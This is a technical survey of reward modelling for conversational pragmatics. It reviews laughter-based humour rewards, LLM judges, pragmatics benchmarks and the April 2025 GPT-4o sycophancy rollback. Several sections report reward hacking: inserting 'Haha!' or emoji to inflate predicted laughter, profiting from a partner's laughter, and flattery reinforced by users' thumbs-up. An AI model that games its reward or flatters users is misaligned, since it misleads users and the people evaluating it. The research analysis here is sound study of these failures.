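SOTOPIA's scores come from a language model, whereas Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Reward Decomposition*, used ratings from the people in the conversation. They used the CANDOR dataset, which contains 1,656 video conversations between people, each about half an hour long. Afterwards, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. An average conversation has 159 turns but only one rating per listener, so the ratings don't show which remarks the listener liked.

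The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and the rating and told it to divide the rating among the speaker's utterances, so that the parts sum to the original rating. A second version also received descriptions of the listener's reactions during each utterance, including facial expression, gaze, nodding and tone of voice. Both versions divided the same rating, so comparing them isolates the effect of the extra context on the labels.

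In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the other person has finished college. The question looks like ordinary interest in the transcript, and the version without the cues scores it as neutral or slightly positive. The version with the cues scores it as clearly negative, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the listener's face or voice may have shown discomfort.

The extra context goes only into the labels. Lee and colleagues trained a small reward model on each set of labels, and both models read only the text of the conversation so far and the reply. They then used PPO to train Llama 2 with each reward model. This design avoids the problem of missing metadata that may have affected KARMA, because the reward models never received the cues as input. But a reward model trained this way can only learn which words tend to please or annoy a listener, and can't detect when a particular listener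 is uncomfortable.

Crowd workers compared the policies' replies on nine criteria. The figures are the percentage of cases in which they credited a policy with the quality, and they could evidently credit more than one policy. SODA is a set of synthetic social dialogues that played no part in the training. The last column is GELI, an earlier method in which researchers write the rule for interpreting facial expressions by hand:

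| Test set and criterion | Llama 2 | Transcript only | Transcript and cues | GELI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDOR, connection | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| CANDOR, positivity | 22.0 | 25.3 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| CANDOR, interest | 8.7 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 19.3 |
| CANDOR, would talk to it again | 16.3 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| CANDOR, makes sense | 94.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 87.0 |
| SODA, connection | 6.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
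| SODA, positivity | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| SODA, interest | 3.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| SODA, would talk to it again | 5.3 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The policy with the cues did better than the transcript-only policy on seven of the nine criteria on each test set, though the gaps on CANDOR are mostly small. On SODA, the transcript-only policy scored below untrained Llama 2 on five criteria, while the policy with the cues scored above Llama 2 on all five. This suggests that the listener's reactions helped the reward model learn something that carries over to other conversations. The evidence is thin because the test sets contain 150 and 100 samples and Lee and colleagues trained each policy only once.

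The reward model seems to retain little of the extra information. Averaged over turns, the model trained with the cues scores an utterance only 0.012 higher when the listener's facial expression is positive than when it isn't. For the transcript-only model, the difference is −0.001.

Training on a social signal alone can also make a model worse. A policy trained only on the listener's facial expression scored 12.7 for connection on CANDOR, compared with 20.7 for Llama 2 without further training. GELI, which combines facial expression with the overall rating, scored highest for connection, but its replies made sense less often than those of either new version.

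### Predicted laughter as a reward

*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) uses laughter as a training signal for humour, with a language model as the audience instead of people. The policy and a partner, also a language model, talk through an office task such as sorting a supply closet. The partner sometimes teases, complains or makes a joke. The policy is not told to be funny. After each of the policy's replies, the audience model continues the conversation as another participant, and the reward depends on the probability that the audience model's response begins with laughter.

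The measure of humour, which Larson calls taste, is

T = average over replies of max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4

where L is the natural logarithm of the probability of laughter. In the October 2026 paper's first training run, L averaged about −14.3, which corresponds to a probability below one in a million. The audience model almost never expects a laugh, so the reward depends on changes in a very small number.

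L is also easy to inflate. Adding "Haha!" to the policy's reply raised L by 6.36 on average, making laughter about 580 times as probable. Adding a laughing emoji made it about 310 times as probable. Larson compared the same 500 conversations with and without each addition, so the additions themselves caused the increases. On the taste scale, "Haha!" adds roughly 0.35 to the score of the reply it follows.

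The first countermeasure stripped laughter from the policy's messages before the audience model read them, but left the partner's laughter in place. If the partner had laughed earlier in the conversation, the policy's next reply scored about 0.10 higher than it did with that laughter removed, whatever the reply said. In the earlier notation, this increase is part of a(x), the situation's contribution to the score.

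GRPO would normally cancel that part because it compares outputs for the same prompt. But here each output is a whole conversation, and the partner's messages differ between conversations. A policy could therefore get credit when the partner happened to laugh. Across 1,600 groups of eight conversations, the partner's laughter was the best single predictor of differences in taste within a group. Everything Larson measured about the policy's own messages explained 1.2% of the variance.

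The final version filters laughter out of both speakers' messages. Eight common cues, including "lol", "hahaha" and two emoji, then had almost no effect on L. Four cues that the filter missed, three emoji and the emoticon "xD", still raised L by 4.4 to 5.6. "(laughs)" kept about 30% of its effect. The policy rarely used the four missed cues, so they can't explain its results, but it might learn to use them with longer or stronger training.

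Here, removing part of the conversation seems to improve the reward, but it also removes useful information, because a partner's laugh can be evidence that a joke worked. Lee and colleagues used that kind of evidence, but their listeners were people whose reactions went into labels before the policy's training began, so the policy could not influence those reactions. In Larson's setup, the policy helps create the conversation that the audience model reads.

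Larson also tried to reward surprise directly, reasoning that a witty reply should differ from the ordinary continuation of a conversation but be close to one with a twist. A program predicted both continuations and measured how similar the reply was to each. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled. A fluency test rejected the shuffled replies, but a later combination of the two tests also rejected some witty ones. Larson used neither test in the reward.

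Three training runs followed, each starting from the previous run's policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The reward combined taste with terms for staying on topic and avoiding repetition. The score for evaluation was

C = F · (1 − S) · (1 + 0.5T) · B

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, S measures self-repetition, and B is zero if any reply contains Chinese characters or text between asterisks. Over 1,000 pairs of conversations, C rose from 0.652 for the starting model to 0.742 for the last run. The number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110. If those 74 conversations had scored the same on average as the starting model's nonzero ones, that change alone would have raised C by 0.059, about two thirds of the 0.090 gain.

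Taste, the humour measure, rose by only 0.0092 in the last run, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. Two repeat evaluations gave 0.0148 and 0.0086. A rise of 0.0092 makes laughter about 18% more probable, which is much smaller than the effect of one "Haha!". In the second run, which doubled the weight on taste to 60%, taste rose by 0.0032, but the gain fell almost to zero when Larson rescored the same conversations with both speakers' laughter removed.

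No one judged whether the trained policy was funnier, and no run used a reward that saw only the reply. There is also some doubt about what the audience model measures. Larson built another scorer from people's ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions. It learned to rank captions, but its rankings of the policy's replies correlated negatively with the laughter predicted by the audience model. At least one of the two must measure humour in conversation poorly. In a small review, Larson preferred the audience model's choices, but that was one person's taste, and in some cases neither reply was funny.

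### Rewarding a policy for using the conversation

In all these experiments, the policy could in principle score well while paying little attention to earlier messages. *CLUE* (Wu, Wu and Goldwasser, 2026) explicitly rewards attention to them in the policy's reasoning, on tasks such as recognising an emotion or a breach of social norms. AttnRM applied a similar idea to the reward model, and its policies improved mainly on summaries.

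In one example, a speaker responds to news of an extravagant gift with an exclamation that could express anger or surprise. The speaker used the same expression playfully earlier in the conversation, which suggests surprise. CLUE's policy infers surprise from that earlier use, while the untrained model answers "anger".

The policy writes out its reasoning and quotes the messages it relies on. A second language model counts the steps that draw a new and relevant conclusion supported by a quotation, and a program checks that the quotations are real. With H such steps, the policy earns

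1 − e^(−H/3)

less a penalty for very long reasoning. One step earns 0.28, two earn 0.49 and four earn 0.74, so further steps bring less and less. The total reward also includes whether the final answer is correct. Wu and colleagues set the weights so that a fully correct answer always earns more than an incorrect one, which stops the policy from collecting quotations at the expense of the answer.

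The baseline for CLUE was a policy with the same starting point, trained only on whether its answers were correct. Both policies saw the same conversations, so the experiment tests the value of rewarding a policy for using context, not the value of giving it context. CLUE scored higher on all eight tasks, by 0.2 to 3.9 points of F1. The largest gains were in recognising emotions, where CLUE scored 64.8 against 61.0 in Mandarin and 66.5 against 62.6 in Japanese, although the training examples were all in Mandarin. Some of the other gains are no larger than the variation between repeated samples from the same policy.

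Human readers found that 85% of CLUE's explanations tied the answer to specific things people had said, compared with 33% for the untrained model. That comparison leaves out the policy trained on correctness alone, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the evidence reward. The policy also only has to label what other people meant in these tasks. Recognising that a remark expresses grief helps in choosing a kind reply, but a policy can label the remark correctly and still reply badly.

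## How pragmatic improvement is measured

Any claim that training improved a model's pragmatics depends heavily on the test behind it. Researchers measure pragmatics in four main ways, which would look like this in the office example:

| Method | What happens in the test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Someone asks "Will Tom be in on Monday?" and hears "He's in Bali." Does this mean yes or no? | Choosing "no" |
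| Explanation | The model explains why a colleague might say "Dibs on his parking space" instead of "Lucky him" | An explanation close to a reference |
| Judged reply | Two policies each answer the news of Tom's death | A person or an LLM judge prefers the policy's answer |
| Live use | Thousands of people chat with one of two versions | Longer conversations, more return visits or more approval |

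### Recognising an implied meaning

If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves", the reply means no. Linguists call an implied meaning like this an implicature. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested language models on 600 such exchanges. For most models, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two texts that differ only in their last word, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". The model passes an exchange if it gives the correct text the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

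Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test with newer base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. OLMo-2 in the table below is one of theirs, and the other results are from Ruis and colleagues:

| Model | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B, base model | 57.7 |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-001, trained to follow instructions | 72.3 |
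| OLMo-2, 32B, base model | 75.5 |
| GPT-4 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4, given five worked examples and told to reason first | 86.5 |
| People, on average | 86.2 |

GPT-4 already matched the average person, and the best human annotator reached only 92%, so the test can't measure much improvement in stronger models. The two base models also differed by 18 points without any reward model. We can therefore learn little about a policy's reward from its score unless we also know its starting model's score.

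A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better use of the conversation either. Some test items need little context. If someone asks "You know all these people?", the answer "Some" implies "not all", as it would in almost any conversation. Other items depend on context. "I've gotta get up early" means no only because the question was whether to stay for a nightcap. Ruis and colleagues labelled 47 items of the first kind and 94 of the second, and models often did worse on the second. GPT-4's lead over a 52-billion-parameter model from Cohere came mostly from the items that need little context. The two models were about equally accurate on the items that depend on it.

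Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that a model can match words instead of working out what they mean. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on 14 tasks with about 28,000 questions. In one question, the model has to decide whether "The ex-slave tasted freedom shortly before she died" means that she experienced freedom or just missed it. One version includes a hint that explains the right reading, and another includes a hint that explains why the wrong reading is wrong. Either hint helps if one understands it, but models were about 20 points less accurate with the second kind, while people's accuracy changed by 1 point. In this example, Llama 2 70B chose the wrong reading, whose wording resembled part of the hint.

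A model can also do well on one task because it has a bias that hurts it on another. When one speaker called a book a quick, entertaining read and the other agreed that it was "a fun little jog", Llama 2 interpreted the agreement as sarcasm. A model that labels every remark sarcastic would identify all the sarcastic ones, so a fair test also needs plenty of sincere remarks.

Even a perfect recognition test would not measure whether a model can turn its understanding into a suitable reply. Ruis and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered "Have you seen my phone?" with "Yes, I have seen your phone". This answers the literal question, but a person would say where the phone is. A recognition test supplies the possible answers, whereas a policy has to write its own reply and decide whether to joke, sympathise or say very little. For example, a model passes the test if it labels a colleague's "I have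 to work" as a "no" to an invitation to Tom's farewell drinks, but it could still give a graceless reply such as "So you're not coming".

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) measures both skills with a party game. A speaker sees a target number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a short clue. A listener then guesses the number. For a target of 70, one person wrote "Early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3. Over 100 such problems, the best large models guessed almost as accurately as people. Qwen3 32B was one of the strong listeners, but people's guesses missed the target by an average of 15.5 points when it wrote the clues, compared with 9.0 when people wrote them. The skills are related, but a policy that interprets clues nearly as well as people do can be much worse than them at writing clues.

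### Explaining why someone said it

A yes-or-no label doesn't capture tone. In *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yang and colleagues proposed evaluating free responses instead. They also argued, according to Yu and colleagues, that preference training can improve pragmatics with almost no loss of general performance.

Yu and colleagues' own test uses pairs of replies that mean the same but have different social effects. In one example, two coworkers are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other could reply "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model must explain what the speaker intends by one of the replies and why they might prefer it to the other. According to the reference explanation, the second reply uses sarcasm to suggest that the gym is a Friday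 routine, and keeps the conversation playful.

GPT-4o wrote 1,298 items of this kind, including the reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked them and kept the 650 that all three approved. This makes the references more reliable, but it probably also removes ambiguous remarks, which often call for tact.

The experiment followed six models through three stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and DPO on preference pairs. GPT-4.1 judged which stage's explanation better captured the speaker's intention. The figures are the later stage's win rates in per cent:

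| Model | SFT over base | DPO over SFT | DPO over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7B | 73.1 | 80.2 | 89.2 |
| OLMo-2, 13B | 72.4 | 76.9 | about 90 |
| OLMo-2, 32B | 43.2 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| OLMoE, 7B | 67.6 | 55.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 73.7 | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 61.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 |

DPO performed best in every comparison. SFT improved five of the six models but made the largest OLMo-2 worse, which doesn't fit Yu and colleagues' summary that every stage brings measurable gains.

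It's less clear what the models got better at. They had trained on general instruction-following and preference data, which presumably teaches a model to answer questions in clear, complete paragraphs. A base model hasn't had this training, so it may lose because it writes worse explanations, even if it understands the remark equally well. GPT-4.1 also classified the winning explanations, and it attributed more of DPO's wins to awareness of social norms and relationships. This is some evidence that writing quality doesn't explain all the wins, but GPT-4.1 had also picked the winners. A recognition test would help because it requires only a yes-or-no answer, but Yu and colleagues give new implicature scores only for base models.

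These results support preference training in general. We can't tell from them whether the preferences need to come from someone who saw the conversation, because the experiment didn't vary that. It also didn't require the models to reply to anyone.

In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) used explanations as training data. In one test item, someone considering buying a flat in New York asks whether the area is crowded and busy, and the answer is "It never sleeps." The model trained only on yes-or-no labels interpreted this as no, while the model also trained on written explanations explained that the area is always bustling and chose yes.

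They trained three small models with and without the reasoning. The figures are F1 scores, from 0 to 100, averaged over three sets of indirect answers:

| Model | Before training | SFT, labels only | SFT, with reasoning | DPO, labels only | DPO, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

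Reasoning helped in five of the six comparisons. The headline gain of 11.12 points is close to the average of all six, but more than half of the combined gain comes from one comparison, in which reasoning beat a very weak baseline by 37.5 points. Without that comparison, the average is about 6 points. The weak baseline was Llama after SFT on labels, which made it worse than it was before training. It scored 42.7 on the set of human-written answers, where always answering "yes" would have scored about 36, so it had probably come to favour one label.

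The DPO results also illustrate how easily a model can learn a shortcut from preference training. GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred reasoning, but it often refused to argue for a wrong answer, so the rejected reasoning came from 50 templates written by a linguist. A policy can therefore tell the two apart by style, without checking whether the reasoning fits the conversation. This might be why Gemma got worse. Sravanthi and colleagues suggest other causes, including that Gemma, unlike the other two models, hadn't had DPO in its original training.

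The benefit carried over to some other tests. Gemma's score on Ruis and colleagues' items rose from 61.4 to 76.4 after SFT with reasoning, but its average on three sets of figurative language and inference questions rose only from 59.0 to 62.3.

A model can give a good explanation and still choose the wrong label. GPT-4o-mini checked the best model's reasoning and found it correct in 29% of the cases where the final answer was wrong. In one case, someone who is asked about big plans for the weekend replies that they have a number of things to do. The model explained that the person probably had significant commitments, then answered "no". A test would count this as a failure to understand if it scored only labels, but as a success if it scored only explanations.

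### Language models and people as judges

Most of the training experiments described earlier had a judge compare whole replies. This comes closer to measuring what we want from a chat model than a recognition test does, but the result is only as reliable as the judge.

The clue-giving game is a useful check because it doesn't ask anyone for an opinion. A clue is good if people guess the number. *On the Same Wavelength?* improves the model's clues by having it write up to 32 candidates and then simulate a listener. It chooses among them with probabilities proportional to

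(speaker's probability of the clue) · (listener's probability of the target, given the clue)

Suppose the scale runs from short to long, the target is 60, and the speaker is considering "Jeans" with probability 0.5 and "Novella" with 0.2. If the simulated listener would guess 60 with probability 0.05 after "Jeans" and 0.4 after "Novella", the products are 0.025 and 0.08. The speaker now chooses "Novella" about three times as often as "Jeans". (These probabilities are invented, but both clues are real. People's guesses averaged 84.4 for "Jeans" and 49.0 for "Novella".)

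This has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, with β = 1 and the logarithm of the listener's probability as the reward. The simulated listener is in effect a reward model, and we can compare how much the clues improve for different judges. The figures are the average distance between guess and target, so lower is better, and Qwen3 32B wrote all the model's clues:

| Who guesses | Model's first clue | Clue chosen with the simulated listener | Human clue |
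|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 9.0 |

The clues improve by 6.7 points when Qwen guesses, 5.3 when Llama does, and 3.6 when people do, so the improvement with human listeners is about half of what Qwen measures. Qwen also now guesses better from the model's clues than from human clues, while people still guess better from human clues. The human clues may have had an advantage, because the researchers used other people's guesses to pick the best one for each problem, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the first two columns.

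The same thing could happen in any experiment where the judge resembles the reward model, such as SAVOIR, which used the same scoring scheme for training and testing. Using a judge from a different model family helps, but here Llama's estimate was still closer to Qwen's than to people's.

Yu and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's ten-point ratings against those of two trained annotators. The rank correlation was about 0.85 for explanations from base and SFT models, but only 0.65 for those from DPO models. Most DPO explanations scored 8 or more, so there was little variation in the scores to correlate. The lower agreement matters when comparing two reward models, because the policies trained with them will usually both be fairly good and the judge has to tell them apart.

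For choices between two explanations, Cohen's kappa was between 0.56 and 0.73, depending on which stages were compared. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it helps to convert it back. Suppose both judge and annotators prefer the SFT explanation in 73% of pairs, as GPT-4.1 did for the smallest OLMo-2. By chance they would agree on

0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61

of the pairs. A kappa of 0.56 then corresponds to agreement on about 83%, or disagreement on one pair in six.

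Whether this is good enough depends on the kind of error. If the judge errs at random in 17% of pairs, a policy that people prefer 60% of the time will win

0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.57

of the comparisons. Random errors make the improvement look smaller. But if every error favours the same policy, perhaps because its replies are longer or more polished, a policy that is no better than its opponent will win 50% + 17% = 67%. Many of the win rates in the training experiments are smaller than that. Comparing only replies of similar length would remove one such bias, and having people rate a sample of each policy's replies would reveal others.

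The judge's input matters as much as the reward model's. When GPT-4.1 rated explanations in Yu and colleagues' experiment, it was given the conversation and the reference explanation. A judge given only two replies to the news about Tom might well rate the joke higher because it is livelier. If the reward model had the same limited input, the policy would learn to joke, and this would count as progress in the evaluation. Testing pragmatics therefore requires giving the judge the conversation, though this doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. A reference can help, but it favours one reading of the situation, so a tactful reply that the reference's author didn't think of may lose points.

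Human raters have a related problem because, like most Reddit voters, they did not take part in the conversation. ComPO's raters, for example, agreed only modestly about which reply a community would upvote.

### Reactions of the people in the conversation

The alternative is to measure how users react. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put more than 40 small chatbots online and collected about 46,000 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. Users could vote each reply up or down but rarely did, so the researchers built rewards from signs of enjoyment in the text, such as laughter and positive sentiment in the user's next message. They then used these rewards to train new chatbots on the recorded conversations.

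They recruited 80 people to talk to the results. The total below is the sum of five ratings out of 7, for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Votes and positive reactions are standardised scores, where higher is better:

| Chatbot | Total rating | Votes | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Trained with a KL penalty, first version | 12.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
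| Trained with a KL penalty, second version | 11.3 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

As intended, the training led users to laugh more and write more positive messages. But they gave the trained chatbots lower ratings and fewer net upvotes. Diversity fell most, from 4.1 to 2.7 and 2.3. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the chatbots kept repeating a few kinds of remark that had drawn good responses in the training data.

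A second set of chatbots, each trained on a single reward, shows the conflict more clearly. The one rewarded for its own positive sentiment got the most positive reactions of the eight and the lowest total rating. If a chatbot keeps telling people how excited it is to meet them, they may well answer politely and still find it tiresome. The chatbot trained on the votes themselves didn't get more upvotes than the others, probably because there were too few votes to learn from. The chatbot that had learned to avoid repeating itself got the highest rating.

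These chatbots were primitive by current standards, so the particular failures may not recur. The general difficulty remains, because a user's next message partly reflects politeness.

Companies with many users can also measure what people do over days or weeks. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to one of two versions and compare the groups, so a difference between large groups is very likely due to the version. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues ran such tests at Chai Research, which runs a platform of entertainment chatbots (*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). They trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour. A chatbot based on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J then wrote several candidate replies, and the system rejected those that the reward model scored low. In tests with groups of 10,000 new users a day,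 this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%.

These are large effects on real behaviour, and they didn't require any further training of the chatbot. But it's hard to say how much of the gain is pragmatic. A conversation can be long because the user is enjoying it or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding a question. In Jaques and colleagues' data, upvoted replies weren't associated with longer conversations. Retention is harder to raise by frustrating users, but they might also return to a chatbot that flatters them. The baseline was the same chatbot without the reward model, so the comparison doesn't show which inputs the reward model needed.

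The best-known failure of live measurement came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model had become absurdly flattering. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was withdrawing the update and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

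OpenAI later published a longer account, and Willison (2025) quotes its main points. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI didn't report results for a version without the new reward, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

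Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off". The testers had been told to look at tone and style, but not specifically at sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the A/B results were favourable.

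The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this problem. They measured engagement time and thumbs-up ratings, as Interconnects notes in its commentary, and the new reward also used those ratings. If users tend to approve of flattery, a policy trained on their approval will flatter them more and also score better in the test. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to post the parking-space joke after Tom's death, and it says the joke is brilliant. The user might press thumbs-up immediately and regret it the next morning, but the reply would already be recorded as a success.

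Giving the reward model more context wouldn't have fixed this, because the users who rated the replies had read the whole conversation and knew more about their own situation than anyone could learn from a transcript. They rated the replies before they could see the consequences. A live comparison of two reward models would therefore need at least one outcome that neither had trained on, such as users' ratings of the advice a week later.

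## Studies comparing reward-model accuracy with trained-model performance

Training and testing a policy for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would rather choose a reward model by its offline accuracy. If more accurate reward models train better chat models, as the *Llama 2* report expected, a study that measures only accuracy, such as VASTU, could also show which reward-model inputs would produce a better chat model. In KARMA, a more accurate reward model did not produce a better Falcon-1B policy, but that was one small policy. Other studies have trained policies on several reward models, so we can look for a general relationship between accuracy and policy performance.

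In 2024, researchers already doubted that a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the policy it trains. Chen and colleagues named the problem in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, and Wen and colleagues examined it in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Frick and colleagues, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared benchmark scores with the performance of policies trained by DPO. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that this kind of test can't show what happens in PPO, because DPO learns from a fixed set of replies.

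### Best-of-N selection and PPO

Best-of-N selection tests a reward model without training a policy. A fixed language model writes N replies to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' scores on a new benchmark with their results in best-of-N selection and in PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factuality, maths, safety and other subjects. For most of these prompts, the reward model has to find the one good reply among four, so guessing scores 25%.

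Researchers used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven tests of maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with its average result across the seven tests.

PPO gave a different picture. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The best-of-16 and PPO columns come from different sets of tests, so they are only comparable down the column:

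| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, similar prompts to PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately weakened | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts from PPO | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

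Eight of the nine reward models in the first row scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, and the ninth scored 49.8. The policies trained with them scored within 1.2 points of one another, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The correlation between reward-model and policy scores is −0.26, but the differences between policies are too small to rank them with confidence. Malik and colleagues also trained very poor reward models on reversed preferences, and these produced worse policies. On these tests, greater accuracy therefore seems to improve policies up to a point, then make little difference.

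Malik and colleagues reported each policy's best checkpoint, which may hide some differences, because a policy that peaks and then gets worse is still scored at its peak. An experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows how much the time of evaluation can matter. The paper trained policies with rewards from two 4-billion-parameter LLM judges, one with extra training as a judge and one without. When the judges reasoned before answering, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 on the paper's Elo scale but fell to 501 by step 460, when the untrained judge's policy was at 542. When the judges answered without reasoning, the trained judge's policy was ahead throughout.

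The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16 selection, but with PPO they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct are fairly similar, since they share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse than the first group, though by less.

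These mismatches strongly affect the overall correlation. Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score and the PPO result correlate at 0.72. Excluding the three deliberately weakened models changes this correlation to −0.72, while the correlation between the benchmark score and the best-of-16 result is still 0.65. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

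The benchmark predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results, which isn't surprising. The benchmark and best-of-N only require the reward model to put a good reply at the top of a short list, whereas PPO also depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary and how well it judges new kinds of reply as the policy changes.

An experiment on conversational context would need to control for the model each reward model is built on. If a reward model that sees only the reply were built on Tulu and one that sees the conversation were built on Llama Instruct, the difference in starting model could easily outweigh any effect of the conversation. Best-of-N wouldn't be a safe substitute for PPO, because the reward model that scores higher on best-of-N could train the worse policy.

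One part of the benchmark, called Focus, tests whether a reward model checks that a reply answers the question asked. In one item, a user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The good reply gives them, while the three bad ones discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment or public opinion. The best reward model got 98.4% of Focus items right, so current models can detect replies that answer a different question. But Focus scores predicted best-of-16 results less well than factuality scores did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the seven tests used, none of which measures the skill directly. A reward model could therefore get better at using the conversation without a visible gain on general tests.

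### Checking the judge's reasons

A reward model can also choose the right reply for the wrong reason. Lai and colleagues studied reward models that compare two replies and write out their reasons before choosing. In their example, a user says that they froze during a presentation and that it went terribly. One reply sympathises and offers ways to recover in a bulleted list. The other explains the anxiety in clinical terms and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers the first reply, but it does so because the list is easier to scan. A policy trained with this reward model might learn to write more lists without learning to write more sympathetic replies.

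Lai and colleagues tested whether reward models gave the right reasons for their choices by comparing those reasons with a reference explanation for each pair of replies. For HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people commented on pairs of replies, Gemini 3 Pro combined several people's judgments into one explanation. For two benchmarks without comments, the researchers told Gemini which reply had won and had it explain why. Gemini then identified the decisive points in each reference and checked whether the reward model's reasons included them. On a sample of 53 explanations, Gemini agreed well with human annotators, with an F1 of 0.90.

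The fidelity score is the share of comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons)

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B was 74.1% accurate but gave wrong reasons for 40.0% of its correct verdicts, so its fidelity score was 44.5%. RRM-32B, a version of the Reward Reasoning Model described earlier, was 74.7% accurate but gave wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, so its fidelity score was 30.6%.

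Lai and colleagues then used PPO to train Qwen3-8B with different reward models. A reply earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to another model's reply and −1 if not, with a limit on length. They scored each trained model by its average on eight tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and chat. This average correlated at 0.947 with the reward model's fidelity on HelpSteer3 and at 0.366 with its accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.96 for fidelity, and 0.38 and 0.22 for accuracy.

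Lai and colleagues don't state how many reward models these correlations cover, but the HelpSteer3 figures fit a total of seven, namely RRM-32B and these six:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, as released | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
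| Qwen3-14B, as released | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

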